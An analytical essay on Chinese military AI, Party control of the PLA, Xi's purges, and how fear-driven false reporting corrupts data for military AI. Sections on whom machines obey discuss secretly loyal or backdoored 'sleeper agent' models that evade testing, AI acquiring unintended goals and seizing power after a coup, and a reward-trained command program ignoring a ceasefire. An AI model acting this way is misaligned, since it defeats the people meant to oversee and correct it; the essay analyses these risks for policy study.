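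Jia's team modelled the program on human commanders, including their experience, ways of thinking, personalities and even their flaws. This choice makes more sense if the program is a stand-in for real commanders in research and training than if the aim was to build the best possible general. Real generals are too busy to fight the same campaign hundreds of times, as a program can. The team wrote that military AI brought both potential and risk, and offered the project as a "viable" way to deal with this. In a simulation, researchers can study how an AI commander behaves without endangering anyone.

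Chen connects the program's confinement to the laboratory with the principle that the Party commands the gun, under which only the CMC may mobilise the PLA. The principle clearly rules out an AI that replaces the CMC, but it is less clear why it would rule out one that commands a brigade. A human brigade commander can't mobilise the PLA either, and has authority only because the CMC granted it. The CMC could in principle grant similar authority to a program.

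The bigger difficulty is that the Party couldn't supervise the program as it supervises a brigade commander. It couldn't threaten the program's career or expel it from the Party, and a commissar sharing command with it would have no personal relationship to draw on and no idea whether it was hiding something. A simpler explanation for the confinement is that the program has fought only simulated wars, in which the enemy behaves as the designers expect, and any sensible army would keep such a program away from real troops.

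The project shows that PLA researchers can study an AI in supreme command, and publish the work, apparently without violating Party doctrine. They let the AI command only in simulation.

### The missing doctrine

"Military rules before algorithms", which the PLA Daily published on 1 October 2026, opens with an argument about winning wars, though its title suggests a statement of how the Party should control machines. It argues that AI has become a focus of competition between the great powers, but that a technical advantage does not automatically become fighting power. An army with no Communist Party could accept this, as well as the article's point that armies must reorganise to benefit from new weapons.

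The title would still make a good motto for Party supervision, because a committee can read a rule and vote on it, while most members would make little sense of an algorithm. This extends the article's argument in a way its author may not have intended. The PLA Daily's October article on trends in military AI is less reassuring for the Party. It cites Engels's remark that technology changes warfare against the will of commanders, and if commanders can't prevent such changes, commissars may not be able to either.

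PLA authors write a great deal about the Party's command and about drones, but they rarely explain in any detail how "the Party commands the gun" applies to unmanned forces. Liu's essay bases obedience to the Party on soldiers' beliefs. *以系统思维推进无人智能作战力量建设* (June 2026), a PLA Daily article on building unmanned forces, begins by calling for a thorough restructuring of technology, operational theory, organisation and ways of thinking. The list does not mention political work, although "organisation" could include it. Mayer reports that *Science of Military Strategy* treats the development of military AI as inseparable from the Party's guidance, but this principle does not provide a procedure for approving software.

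The PLA may have worked on this problem without publishing much about it, since any country would keep secret its detailed rules on who can launch or stop a drone. Chinese authors may also find the subject awkward, because to explain why a drone should sometimes disobey its commander they would have to discuss whether a PLA commander might mutiny. Or the specialists in political work may not have caught up with the engineers. The published evidence doesn't strongly favour any of these explanations.

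### AI that teaches and watches soldiers

The Party could also use AI to monitor the soldiers who remain. In July 2022 a state-backed AI institute in Hefei advertised a system that monitored people's facial expressions and brain activity as they studied Party material, to measure how well they absorbed it. The institute took the advertisement down after it drew criticism. The system was for Party members in general, but the PLA would be an obvious customer if it worked.

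Even an accurate system of this kind would have trouble distinguishing disloyal soldiers from loyal ones, because there are probably few disloyal ones. If ten of 10,000 soldiers would join a mutiny, a system that identified all ten and wrongly accused only 5 per cent of the others would produce about 510 suspects. About 98 per cent of them would be loyal, and being investigated might make them less so. Soldiers would also learn to control their facial expressions. Whoever ran the system could use it to accuse rivals, so the Party would need to supervise that person too.

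Using AI to teach is less ambitious and more likely to be useful. A language model could answer soldiers' questions about Party doctrine at any hour and adapt its explanations to each soldier, which would save political officers a lot of time. But the instructor in Liu's border regiment also learned about his soldiers' mood when he asked them why they were there. If he left the conversation to a computer, he might know them less well when he needed to judge whether they would follow him.

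### Models that must uphold Party values

China's civilian regulators already require AI models to be politically reliable in a limited sense. The interim rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require providers to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system. The rules cover services offered to the public in mainland China and exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering such services, which appears to exempt a closed military system. China's data security law leaves the protection of military data to the Central Military Commission.

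The requirements can still reach the PLA indirectly. A company that trains a model for the Chinese public will train it to avoid forbidden subjects, and the model may still avoid them when a military user adopts it. The PLA's interest in DeepSeek's models makes this a realistic possibility. Mayer also suggests that the Party's demand for political reliability may lead to ideological filters in the training data, settings or outputs of military AI. Mayer infers this from the doctrine of Party leadership and does not identify a military system that has such filters.

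Political filters could make a military model less useful. An intelligence officer who asks how Taiwan's voters would react to a blockade needs an accurate answer, and a model trained to repeat the official view might not give one. Filters would also do little for political control, because restricting what a model writes about the Party doesn't affect whose orders it carries out. A model that refused to criticise Xi could still help a mutinous general plan the fastest route to Beijing if he concealed his purpose.

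## Why a ruler might trust machines more than officers, or less

The Party supervises the PLA largely to stop generals from turning against the Party, and Xi has removed so many generals since 2023 that he evidently doubts how well this supervision works. A ruler in that position might want machines to do some of the officers' work, and some Western analysts think China's leaders are tempted. Machines would free him from some of the risks that come with generals, but would make him depend on other people, such as the engineers who build them.

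### The purge of the high command

The purges began in July 2023 with the leaders of the Rocket Force, which operates China's land-based missiles. Several dozen generals and admirals have lost their posts in this wave, according to China Leadership Monitor, a journal on Chinese politics.

The CMC lost five of its members in just over two years. Asia Society's *IBB Elite Politics* (2026) dates the fall of Li Shangfu to October 2023, of Miao Hua to November 2024 and of He Weidong, a vice-chairman, to October 2025. On 24 January 2026 the defence ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, the senior vice-chairman, and Liu Zhenli, the chief of the Joint Staff Department, which plans operations. Lim describes them as the last two men at the top of the PLA with substantial operational experience. That left only Xi and Zhang Shengmin, a career discipline inspector who has never commanded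 troops in the field.

Xi has also purged people whose job was to keep other officers loyal. Miao, who ran the Political Work Department, is the most senior political officer to be purged. He and the commander of the theatre that faces Taiwan were among nine officers whose removal the Party's Central Committee approved in October 2025, according to CNA's *Military Purges at China’s Fourth Plenum Have Implications for Readiness* (2025).

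The official charges against Zhang Youxia and Liu combine disloyalty, corruption and harm to the army's fighting ability. A PLA Daily editorial accused them of having "seriously trampled upon and undermined" the Chairman Responsibility System, in a translation printed in the Sinocism newsletter *PLA purges intensify*. The editorial also blamed them for "tremendous damage" to the building of combat capability, according to Jiang's (2026) state newspaper report, *‘Zero tolerance’ in anti-graft war*.

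Jamestown Foundation's *Zhang Youxia’s Differences with Xi Jinping Led to His Purge* compares this wording with the earlier case against He Weidong, whom the Party accused only of having "seriously undermined" the system. It interprets the older phrase as a charge of obstructing Xi's orders and the newer one as a charge of openly defying them. One extra verb is weak evidence for that distinction, although the Party chooses such verbs carefully. Lim thinks the real reasons remain uncertain.

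In August 2026 Lim pointed out that Xi could refill the CMC quickly, because it would take only one session of the Central Committee. The committee held its fifth plenum from 26 to 29 October but added no one to the CMC. It confirmed the expulsion of 33 people from the Party, including Zhang Youxia and Liu, as the Chinese news outlet Caixin reported, and it promoted Zhang Shengmin to the Politburo. He was still the only CMC member besides Xi, according to ABC News' *China elevates a military general to Politburo, seeks to strengthen party discipline* (2026), which carries an Associated Press report. IANS's *Empty seats at China's plenum hint at how Xi will remake elite* (2026), a summary of an article in The Diplomat, also reports that the plenum added nobody, but it gives the number of filled posts besides Xi's as three, which conflicts with the Associated Press and is probably a mistake.

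Lim suggests that Xi might tolerate the vacancies because he considers political reliability worth the damage to the army's readiness, or because he regards the commission as largely ceremonial now that authority runs through him and his personal staff. A simpler explanation, given in the article that IANS summarises, is that Xi has too few full generals to choose from and cannot be sure which of them are clean. The commander of the navy and the political commissar of the air force both missed the plenum without public explanation.

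Xi is still looking for officers he can trust. He promoted two to the rank of general on 3 July, according to Xinhua's *Xi presents orders to promote two military officers to rank of general* (2026), and observers expect him to rebuild the CMC at the Party Congress in the second half of 2027. By one estimate that Lim cites, permanent appointees hold barely a fifth of the PLA's key leadership positions, and interim officers hold nearly half.

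### The substitution thesis

The purges coincide with heavy Chinese investment in military AI, and the substitution thesis connects the two. Its best-known source, the *Foreign Affairs* article *China's AI Arsenal* (Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul, 2026), argues that the leadership in Beijing has little confidence in the PLA's command structure and fears that a fast-changing war would overwhelm it. Decision-support systems, which collect information, predict what an enemy will do and suggest responses, could help by partly making up for the PLA's lack of battlefield experience. The article says the PLA "may be tempted" to use them as alternatives to a weak and inexperienced officer corps.

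This claim is more cautious than the one people often attribute to the article. The article doesn't name Xi, and it is mainly about incompetent officers, not officers who might mutiny. Decision support does much more to address incompetence than disloyalty. A program that suggests workable plans would help a loyal colonel who can't work out how to move three battalions across a river under fire, but it would also help a disloyal colonel carry out a mutiny.

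Nouwens (2025), of the International Institute for Strategic Studies in London, writes in *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs* that if corruption continues to plague the PLA's high ranks, its leadership "could seek" AI-enabled command and control to overcome potential disloyalty. The investigations of January 2026, three months later, suggest that the corruption has continued, which gives the leaders a motive but doesn't show that they are acting on it.

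To protect Xi from disloyal officers, an AI system would have to take decisions away from them, not just advise them. This application seems the furthest off, so it wouldn't help a ruler who is worried about his generals now. Nouwens reports that PLA researchers see AI-enabled command as the next step, but a distant one. The obstacles include unreliable systems, bias, political risk, and shortages of trustworthy data and talented people.

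Elsa Kania, in her earlier writing, thought that PLA command culture could push the army either towards automation or away from it. Leaders who have little confidence in their personnel may want to automate what those personnel do. But a Party used to centralised control may be as reluctant to give authority to a machine as to a subordinate. Both tendencies could operate at once if the leadership automates the work of junior officers and keeps the important decisions for itself.

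### What the PLA has tried to buy

Most of the evidence behind the Foreign Affairs article comes from purchasing documents. For *China's Military AI Wish List*, a longer CSET study, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) drew on more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024 to attract bids from Chinese companies. They used keywords and a language model to find the requests, then read a large subset themselves.

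The PLA asked for a wide range of decision-support systems. Some would search news and social media to predict unrest and political tensions abroad. One would help commanders at the operational level, between strategy and tactics, plan their response to major international and domestic events. Another would let users control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. A system like this last one might interest a distrustful ruler because it could reduce how many people have to cooperate in an operation.

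These documents are good evidence that the PLA wants AI to help with decisions, but much weaker evidence about why. The executive summary of the CSET study states flatly that the PLA sees decision support as a way to compensate for weaknesses in its officer corps. The study's later discussion says only that the PLA "may be particularly interested" for this reason, and for that sentence it cites Bresnick's December 2024 essay in Foreign Affairs rather than any of the 9,000 requests. The claim about distrust may well be right, but it comes from the researchers' wider knowledge of the PLA.

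Armies that trust their officers buy similar systems, as the study acknowledges. The United States has Maven, Ukraine has Delta, and Israel has Lavender and Gospel. China's published requests for such systems are therefore weak evidence that its leaders distrust their officers. Suppose an analyst starts with a 50 per cent estimate that China's leaders want AI because of this distrust. If distrustful leaders had a 95 per cent chance of publishing such requests, and leaders with ordinary military reasons had a 90 per cent chance, seeing the requests should raise the estimate only to about 51 per cent (0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.90)).

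The sample has other limits. It contains no classified documents or requests for major weapons systems, and the researchers don't know which projects produced anything the PLA adopted. Many of the contracts were small and required delivery within three to six months, so they were probably experiments. All the contracts predate the investigation of Zhang Youxia by at least a year, so they can't be a response to it, although the wider purge had begun by then.

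Some of the requests suggest using AI differently, to watch people. One was for a system that would score personnel's risk by the number and severity of the dangerous websites they had registered on, such as gambling and loan sites that could expose them to blackmail. The researchers could not tell whether the targets were PLA members or other users. If they were PLA members, the request fits the Party's traditional approach better than it fits the substitution thesis, because an army monitors officers it intends to keep using.

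How the PLA sets up the AI systems it buys would be better evidence of whether it trusts its field commanders, but purchase requests rarely include this detail. If it distrusted them, it might send a system's recommendations to Beijing and the commander at the same time, or require a code from Beijing before the commander could reject a recommendation. If it only wanted commanders to perform better, it would let them use the system as they liked.

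### What the PLA Daily can show about Xi

Lim replies that the PLA's own newspaper rejects the substitution thesis and insists on human command. Lim also argues that if the newspaper's view of command is right, experienced commanders matter more than they would under the substitution thesis, so removing them does more damage.

The newspaper's articles are good evidence against the view that substituting AI for officers is PLA doctrine. They do not refute the claim that Xi wants AI because he thinks his officers are incompetent or treacherous, since the newspaper would probably print the same articles whether or not that were true. Xi would have little reason to announce such a motive to officers whose cooperation he still needed.

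Lim does not deny that Xi has this motive. The same article describes the purges as reflecting distrust in human commanders and the turn to AI as reflecting hope that machines can compensate, and it ends by calling AI a possible "wager" by Xi. Lim objects that the wager may fail because it depends on an army that has publicly committed itself to human command. Lim's disagreement with the Foreign Affairs article is therefore less about what the leadership wants than about whether it will get it.

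Xi's public actions are a little more informative than the newspaper, and they seem to favour officers over machines. The plenum's main product was a resolution on how the Party should govern itself, and it called for officials with "firm political commitment" and professional competence, according to Xinhua's *CPC plenum concludes, adopting resolution on persevering with full, rigorous Party self-governance* (2026). In the same year Xi told the PLA to put modern weapons in the hands of politically committed people. A leader who had given up on officers would not need to work so hard to find better ones. But Xi could be replacing officers now because he has to, while also investing in machines that would let a later CMC manage with fewer officers.

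### What machines offer a ruler

The general case for preferring machines applies beyond China. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, notes that even dictators need soldiers to fight, civil servants to carry out policy, and workers to keep the economy going. Each group can refuse, which limits what a ruler can do. If AI systems could do these jobs, and developers had made the systems obey only the ruler, the ruler would no longer need these people's support.

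A ruler might trust machines more than officers because a machine has no ambitions or career of its own, unless something has gone wrong in its training. A general may want to be president or, as Jack Paine argues, may calculate that he would do well enough under the next regime. A machine also has no relatives among the protesters it is ordered to suppress. Egypt's army held back in 2011, and a ruler in Mubarak's position would presumably have liked a force that could not hesitate.

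Machines also reduce the number of people the ruler has to keep happy. An autocrat normally secures military loyalty with money, promotions and some share of power. Forethought points out that after a coup the new ruler could replace even loyal supporters with AI, leaving nobody with the means to bargain. It also thinks strikes and civil disobedience might lose their force once machines do the work.

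Forethought's argument depends on AI surpassing the best human experts in areas such as weapons design and strategy, and on armies putting that AI in charge of robots that can replace soldiers. Models have improved greatly since the report appeared in April 2025, but armies still consist mainly of people.

Lian (2026) argues in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* that AI gives autocrats unprecedented surveillance powers, but they still need people to act on what it finds, and those people can shirk, defect or disobey. Cameras might identify 10,000 demonstrators in an afternoon, but the police then have to find and arrest them, and an officer who sympathises with the demonstrators can report that nobody was at home. Lian expects the costs for autocrats to rise in unexpected ways.

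Lian's point gives a ruler a reason to want machines that can also do the enforcing. Enforcement would be harder to automate than combat, since arresting someone in a crowded flat takes more judgement and dexterity than shooting at a vehicle in open country. A force that could shoot but not arrest might turn a small protest into a large one. Soldiers who hesitate also have some value to a ruler. If troops in several cities start making excuses, he can learn that support for the regime is collapsing and may have time to offer concessions. Robots would carry on until ordered to stop, so he might not get that warning.

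### Whom the machine would obey

A machine that serves Xi without ambition or sympathy would serve his successor, or a usurper, in the same way. A general who overthrows a ruler today still has to win over the rest of the army. With an automated army, he could command the whole force just by gaining control of the system that gives the orders. A coup would therefore gain him more and be easier to consolidate. Plotters might not even need the whole system, since according to Forethought, coups have sometimes succeeded with just a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening.

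Developers would also have to specify whom the machines obey. Forethought imagines a country that buys robot soldiers during a crisis and has them trained to obey both the law and the head of state, without settling which comes first. In China, a conflict between Xi and the law is less likely to be the problem, because the law already gives the CMC chairman command. A conflict between Xi and the Party would be harder to resolve. If the machines obey Xi personally, the Party can't remove him, and it can't easily transfer control of them when he dies. If they obey whoever chairs the CMC, control depends on who can change the chairman's name in the system. Programmers would have had to choose between Jiang Zemin and Hu Jintao from 2002 to 2004, when Jiang held the chairmanship and Hu led the Party.

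A ruler could not be sure that his engineers had built what he asked for. A developer could build a system that appears to serve the state but is designed to advance someone else's interests, a danger Forethought calls "secret loyalty". Researchers have already built small-scale demonstrations, known as sleeper agents, which behave normally until a particular signal appears. If AI systems help to build their successors, a secretly loyal one could pass the loyalty on, and the people who inspect the later system might never have seen the earlier one.

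Tests are a poor defence against a drone that disobeys only when it receives a certain phrase. It would pass 150 tests, or even 10,000, unless a tester happened to use the phrase. Testers would probably catch a drone that disobeyed a random 2 per cent of its orders, since it would pass 150 tests in a row only about 5 per cent of the time (0.98^150).

The ruler would therefore have to trust the engineers, and in China he would have to do so without the usual means of supervision. The CSET study found that the PLA was using its public requests to reach commercial companies outside the traditional defence industry, including some that had never worked with it. The PLA also wanted models from DeepSeek. The officers who choose among the bids and test the products belong to the officer corps that Xi is purging for corruption, so a ruler who buys machines still needs officers who won't take bribes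 from contractors.

Engineers may still be easier to control than generals. They have no troops personally loyal to them, and most have no experience of organising a revolt. The Party could vet them, watch them and divide the work so that nobody understood all of it, though this would also make it harder for anyone to notice that a part is wrong. Forethought thinks the greatest risk of secret loyalties comes from the leaders of AI projects, because they can give instructions to everyone else and, as AI takes over the programming, may not need to tell any other person about the plan.

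Systems can also acquire aims that nobody intended. Forethought considers plotters who stage a coup with AI that appears to share their goals but doesn't, because its developers unknowingly failed to give it the right ones. Such a coup might succeed for a while, until the AI systems seized power themselves. A ruler who relied on such systems to stay in office would run a similar risk.

A less dramatic failure could come from the scoring system in a war game. In reinforcement learning, a program's actions receive scores, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Suppose the PLA trains a command program this way on thousands of simulated battles and awards points for destroying enemy ships. Xi wants the program to win wars and obey him, but the training rewards high scores. In most battles, both aims lead to the same decisions. But if Xi ordered a ceasefire while enemy ships were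 still within range, the program might keep attacking, and the developers might not discover this beforehand unless they had simulated a ceasefire.

### Ten officers or one model

To compare these risks, suppose a ruler orders ten units to defend the capital. In one case, each unit has an officer with a 10 per cent chance of refusing, independently of the others. In the other, the same AI model runs all ten units. It has a 2 per cent chance of a hidden flaw that makes every unit fail at once, and otherwise it works perfectly.

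The machines look much better on average. The ruler should expect one of the ten officers to refuse, and there is a 65 per cent chance that at least one will. With the model, the expected loss is 0.2 units, and there is a 98 per cent chance that he loses none.

The comparison changes if the ruler fears losing the capital, which would probably take the failure of several units together. Some officers will often refuse, but because they decide independently, the chance that five or more of the ten refuse is only 0.16 per cent. The chance that he loses five or more units because the model fails is 2 per cent, about 12 times as high, because a model failure affects every unit at once.

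However, officers do not decide independently. They went to the same academies, they talk to each other, and coup plotters try to recruit others beforehand. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance of a plot, and each officer refuses with a probability of 0.8 if there is one and about 0.063 if there is not. The ruler should still expect one refusal on average, but the chance of losing five or more units rises from 0.16 per cent to about 5 per cent, which is worse than with the model.

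| Who runs the ten units | Expected units lost | Chance of losing five or more | Chance of losing all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten independent officers | 1 | 0.16% | 1 in 10 billion |
| Ten officers who may be plotting | 1 | 5.0% | 0.5% |
| One shared model | 0.2 | 2% | 2% |
| Two separate models, five units each | 0.2 | 4.0% | 0.04% |

The probabilities are made up, and nobody knows the real ones. A different guess about the chance of a plot or of a hidden flaw could reverse the ranking. But the example does show that a ruler should compare how likely many officers are to fail together with how likely many machines are, rather than comparing the average officer with the average machine.

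Traditional coup-proofing can be understood in the same way. A ruler who sets up rival forces, or has commissars report through their own chain, makes it harder for officers to coordinate, so each officer's decision to refuse an order depends less on what the others do. Purges may have the same effect. Lim cites an argument by Christopher Nye that Xi's purges are destroying the PLA's informal networks and isolating its officers from each other. Isolated officers would find it difficult to organise a plot. But purges also give officers a common grievance, and those who expect to be purged next have less to lose by joining a plot.

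The equivalent for machines is to use more than one model, as in the last row of the table. Forethought recommends that governments buy military AI from several providers, and that no single person should direct enough of it to stage a coup. An autocrat could accept the first recommendation but would want to exempt himself from the second. With two separately built models, each running five units, the chance of losing all ten falls from 2 per cent to 0.04 per cent. The chance of losing at least five roughly doubles, because either model might fail.

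Those figures again assume independence, and models can share flaws for much the same reasons officers share grievances. Two companies may start from the same open model, train on the same military data or hire engineers from the same laboratory. If both of the PLA's suppliers had adapted a DeepSeek model, a flaw in the original could be present in all ten units. The ruler's situation would then resemble the third row, though he would believe it matched the fourth.

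## How purges and fear corrupt the data military AI needs

Two separately built models can also fail together if both rely on the same false information. Much of what a headquarters knows about its own army comes from officers' reports, and Xi's purges have given officers more reason to make those reports look good.

### From a frightened officer to a confident machine

Suppose a colonel finds that a third of his brigade's vehicles don't run. Admitting this might normally lead to an unpleasant meeting, but during an anti-corruption campaign it could prompt investigators to ask where the maintenance money went.

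*The Inevitability of Chinese Military Purges* (Pierce, 2026) counts more than 100 senior leaders removed since 2022 and argues that officers in such a system try above all to avoid visible failure. Pierce expects more scripted exercises and inflated readiness reports, though both were already common. *The Mountaintop Mirage* (Nye, 2026) adds that officers used to have powerful patrons who could protect them if something went wrong. The purges have removed many of these patrons, and Nye concludes that officers no longer pass honest assessments upwards.

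The evidence for this conclusion is indirect. Nye reports that exercises around Taiwan took 12 to 19 days to go from political order to deployment in 2025, up from three or four days in 2024. This suggests that the army has become slower, but not necessarily that its reporting has become less truthful.

Pierce and Nye argue that the result is a misinformed leader. Lim extends the argument to software, which also takes in officers' reports. In August 2026, the PLA Daily described a staff officer typing his battalion's gunnery scores into a "military training information system", which produced a training profile of each unit with one click. Any false scores would have made those profiles inaccurate.

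A false report can cause errors in an AI system in two ways. If the system uses the report as an input, it gives bad advice on that occasion, and a corrected report fixes the problem. If developers train a model on the report, it learns something untrue about the army, such as that crews usually reload in four minutes when they take seven. The error may persist after officers start telling the truth, until somebody retrains the model.

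### A readiness figure at three levels of command

In a hypothetical force of 500 amphibious vehicles, 300, or 60 per cent, would start tomorrow. The battalion commanders report 70 per cent because they include vehicles that mechanics should finish this week. Their brigade commanders raise the figure to 80, assuming that the spare parts they ordered will arrive. The group army, the next level up, has a target of 90 per cent and reports 90. Each level adds ten points. The battalion and brigade commanders have an excuse for doing so, but the group army may not.

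A planning system in Beijing must now work out whether the force can carry out a landing that needs 400 vehicles. If it assumes that each of the 500 vehicles has a 90 per cent chance of working, it expects 450 to work, with a standard deviation of about seven (√(500 × 0.9 × 0.1)). It therefore calculates a more than 99.9 per cent chance that at least 400 will work and recommends the landing, which will be 100 vehicles short.

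The system does the arithmetic correctly. It allows for random breakdowns but not for officers who all exaggerate in the same direction. Collecting more reports would not help, because these exaggerations don't cancel out in a large sample the way random errors tend to.

The designers could tell the system to discount what officers report. In this case, multiplying by two-thirds would give the right answer. But they would need a true count to know the right discount. The discount would also make a brigade that honestly reported 60 per cent appear to have only 40, so its commander would soon learn to exaggerate like everyone else.

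### Hidden failures in an armed police unit

There is good evidence that Chinese units hide their failures, some of it from the PLA Daily. The newspaper's *“败绩清单”：一种亮堂堂的清醒* (August 2026) describes a Zhejiang unit of the People's Armed Police, a paramilitary force under the CMC. A staff officer there kept more than ten old ledgers in which every page looked excellent, but he knew that some of the figures hid problems. When the unit told its companies to list their failures, they all handed in blank lists. He phoned to ask why, and they all said they had no problems.

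The people in this story were worried about awards, promotion and embarrassment, and nobody mentions the purges. Officers would therefore probably keep misreporting even if the purges stopped. But the purges make the penalty for looking bad much worse, particularly for senior officers.

The Zhejiang unit encouraged honesty by keeping failures that people reported and corrected themselves out of their personal files, and later giving credit for them in annual evaluations. It punished concealment. Within three months the list grew from six entries to 48, of which the unit had resolved 35. The approach is sensible, although this is a model story in an official newspaper and the credit may encourage people to confess to trivial faults. It would be hard to extend to the top of the PLA, because a unit's leaders can forgive a failed radio link but can't promise a general that investigators will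 leave him alone.

### Lim's search for the missing link

Lim searched the PLA Daily for signs that the army sees the danger to its AI. About 340 articles linked AI to training data, data quality or similar subjects. The annual number rose from nine in 2018 to 77 in 2025, and there were 71 in the first half of 2026 alone. Some contain specific warnings, such as that a model with skewed training data may direct fire at secondary targets, or that a model trained on too narrow a set of examples may score well in tests and perform badly elsewhere.

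The newspaper has also been writing more about lying. The phrase "data fabrication" (*shuju zaojia*) appeared six times in 2025 and 24 times in the first half of 2026, eight times the 2025 rate. Terms for false or concealed reporting appear in 50 to 70 articles a year.

Well over a hundred articles discuss both AI and data integrity, but Lim found none that connected officers' fear of the purges to bad data in military AI. Lim tried several combinations of search terms, and the matches concerned civilian statistical fraud, enemy manipulation or technical flaws in datasets. A keyword search could miss an indirect reference, but the Zhejiang story fits the pattern. It appeared after the period Lim's data cover, and it discusses false ledgers at length without mentioning AI.

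Lim gives two possible explanations for the silence. Either nobody can print the connection, because an author would have to argue in the CMC's own newspaper that its chairman's campaign makes officers lie, or the PLA has not noticed it. Lim thinks open sources cannot settle which is right. Censorship seems likelier, since the newspaper's readers already know that models depend on good data and that officers falsify data, and could easily connect the two. However, different people may write about algorithms and about discipline, so neither group may have made the connection.

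Lim argues that if the subject is unprintable, the PLA can't use its press to debate it or circulate remedies. It could still do both in classified documents, but secrecy may not help much, because a specialist raising the problem in a secret meeting would have the same reasons for caution as one writing for publication.

### The rules against fake readiness

China's leaders know that units fake their results. In December 2025 the PLA announced revised disciplinary rules, in force from 1 January 2026, meant to eradicate "fake combat capabilities", according to The Star's *Chinese military issues new rules to ‘prioritise strict political discipline’* (2025). Lim reports that the rules also warn against "false war-preparedness" and "fabricated training results". The new rules may partly explain why the PLA Daily wrote more about data fabrication in 2026.

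The newspaper did not give full details of the rules, and Tang notes that the PLA has recently been withholding the complete texts of its regulations. So it is hard to know how investigators define a fabricated result, or whether an officer who confesses to one gets any leniency.

Earlier measures had similar aims. The CMC's first regulation on supervising military training sent out inspectors and set criteria for identifying malpractice, according to the South China Morning Post's *China's military tackles combat readiness with new regulation*. Asia Society's *PLA Watch #1* (2025) reports that guidelines from January 2025 made failures of military preparedness grounds for discipline. In May 2026 the CMC issued more rules on supervising senior officers, according to Caixin's *China’s Military Issues New Rules to Tighten Oversight of Senior Officers* (2026).

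Punishing officers for poor preparedness gives them a reason to hide it, which works against the penalties for lying. Suppose that admitting a shortfall does one unit of damage to an officer's career, and that getting caught faking does five. Faking then does less damage on average if the chance of getting caught is below 20 per cent (1 ÷ 5). The CMC has been increasing the penalties for faking, which lowers that threshold, but also the penalties for being unprepared, which raises it.

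The official view, expressed in an editorial quoted by Andrew Erickson (2026), an American specialist on the Chinese military, is that the PLA becomes more combat-ready the more it fights corruption. This may be partly right. China Leadership Monitor finds more support in officers' biographies for the view that most purges aim to clean up corruption-prone parts of the PLA and prepare it for war, although it says the scale of the purges has probably set that work back. If investigators mainly removed officers who faked results, the remaining officers would have good reason to be honest.

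But the survivors have to be able to tell why their colleagues were purged. Pierce points out that the charges against Zhang Youxia were generic and the Party has published no detailed account of what he did. An officer who can't tell whether a general was purged for lying, failing or having the wrong friends learns mainly to avoid attention, and reporting that everything is fine usually attracts less attention than reporting a crisis.

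### Reports and sensors

According to Lim, the military AI systems most exposed to false reporting are decision-support tools that use readiness assessments, logistics data and personnel records. Systems for targeting, computer vision or tracking submarines are less exposed because they learn mostly from sensors such as sonar, whose readings don't depend on what officers report.

The distinction weakens the thesis that AI could substitute for capable commanders. The tools that might do so need accurate data on the condition of the army's own forces, which officers have the most reason to misstate. China could therefore have excellent systems for finding American ships and poor ones for deciding whether to attack them.

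Even with sensors, people still choose where to put them, label what they record and decide which exercises to record. If an exercise follows a script in which the attackers always win, the cameras will accurately record a staged victory, and a model trained on the footage may overestimate how well the attack would work.

### Simulation in place of combat

The PLA has not fought a major war since it invaded Vietnam in 1979, so it has little combat data of its own. *AI Dependence and Political Blind Spots Undermine Beijing's War Strategy*, published by the Foreign Policy Research Institute, an American think tank, argues that the PLA is using wargames, predictive models and algorithmic planning as a substitute. According to the paper, simulations lack the chaos of real combat, and subordinates filter intelligence to suit the leadership, so models trained on that intelligence may give Beijing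 an inflated idea of its chances in a war over Taiwan.

These weaknesses make each other worse. An army at war quickly finds out if its missiles miss more often than reports claimed, but a simulator may use the claimed hit rate as a setting. The program then uses the same false number to recommend a plan and to calculate how well it worked, so running more simulations won't reveal the mistake. Officers with combat experience might find the result implausible, but the PLA had few of them, and the purges have removed some.

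The Foreign Policy Research Institute does not identify a PLA system trained on censored intelligence, so its argument describes a risk rather than a known failure. Its claim that AI cannot adapt to surprise will weaken as AI improves. Filtered intelligence is a more lasting problem, because even a more capable model may not be able to infer what officers left out.

The PLA is trying to make its simulations more realistic. *用好AI为战斗力赋能，“虚拟战场”越来越接近实战* (Zhang Kejin, Li Bingfeng and Mao Zhipeng, 2026), an October PLA Daily report, describes a Rocket Force brigade whose troops had complained that simulated training felt like a video game. The brigade used AI to upgrade the system, which now copies the movements of real troops and equipment into the virtual battle in real time. It also measures which teams react slowly, something examiners used to judge partly by impression. In the drill the journalists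 watched, the brigade's jamming failed and an enemy drone kept coming, so the simulator does sometimes show its users failing. Measuring real crews helps correct the army's false beliefs about its own forces, but not about its enemy.

### Could the centre bypass lying officers?

A ruler who can't trust his officers' reports might try to do without them. If every vehicle in the invented example automatically sent its engine data to Beijing, the planning system would count 300 working vehicles and advise against the landing. By this argument, AI would give officers less control over information, and fear would distort the data less.

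The PLA already uses automatic measurement on a small scale. *标尺增“智”、练兵提“质”，“AI考官”让违规动作无处遁形* (Lu Jun, Wang Xinglai and Liu Weijiao, 2026) describes an "AI examiner" that scores fitness tests in a Rocket Force unit. A junior soldier surnamed Xu had done 12 pull-ups when the system stopped counting. He appealed, and a slow-motion video showed that he had not straightened his elbows. Another soldier said the system recognises only the standard, not the person. The PLA Daily reported in October that a training platform for telephone operators in the Information Support Force records their delays and mistakes to the millisecond.

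In her commentary on the AI examiner, Liu writes that human examiners sometimes misjudged or were too lenient. So the newspaper presents AI as the solution to human unreliability, which it blames on laxity instead of fear.

The argument works well for things a machine can count, but it is much weaker for judgements about whether a brigade could land under fire or whether its officers work well together. Even the counting still involves people. In the Rocket Force unit, they enter the parameters, calibrate the cameras and watch for whatever the equipment misses, and other supervisors watch them. Lu and Wang do not describe any data going directly to Beijing.

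Officers can also make sensor data misleading without falsifying anything. One company commander in the Zhejiang unit kept a spotless record by making the training easier, and an automatic system would have recorded the same scores. Closer measurement might even encourage this, since an officer who can no longer hide a failure has more reason to avoid exercises he might fail.

Beijing also has an easier way to catch crude exaggeration. Inspectors could arrive unannounced and try to start 20 of the 500 vehicles, chosen at random. If only 60 per cent of the force were serviceable, the chance that 18 or more would start would be less than 0.5 per cent, so the inspection would almost certainly expose the reported 90 per cent as false. A PLA brigade in Tibet that had been lax about make-up tests now uses surprise inspections, films the tests and requires three signatures on each score, according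 to the PLA Daily.

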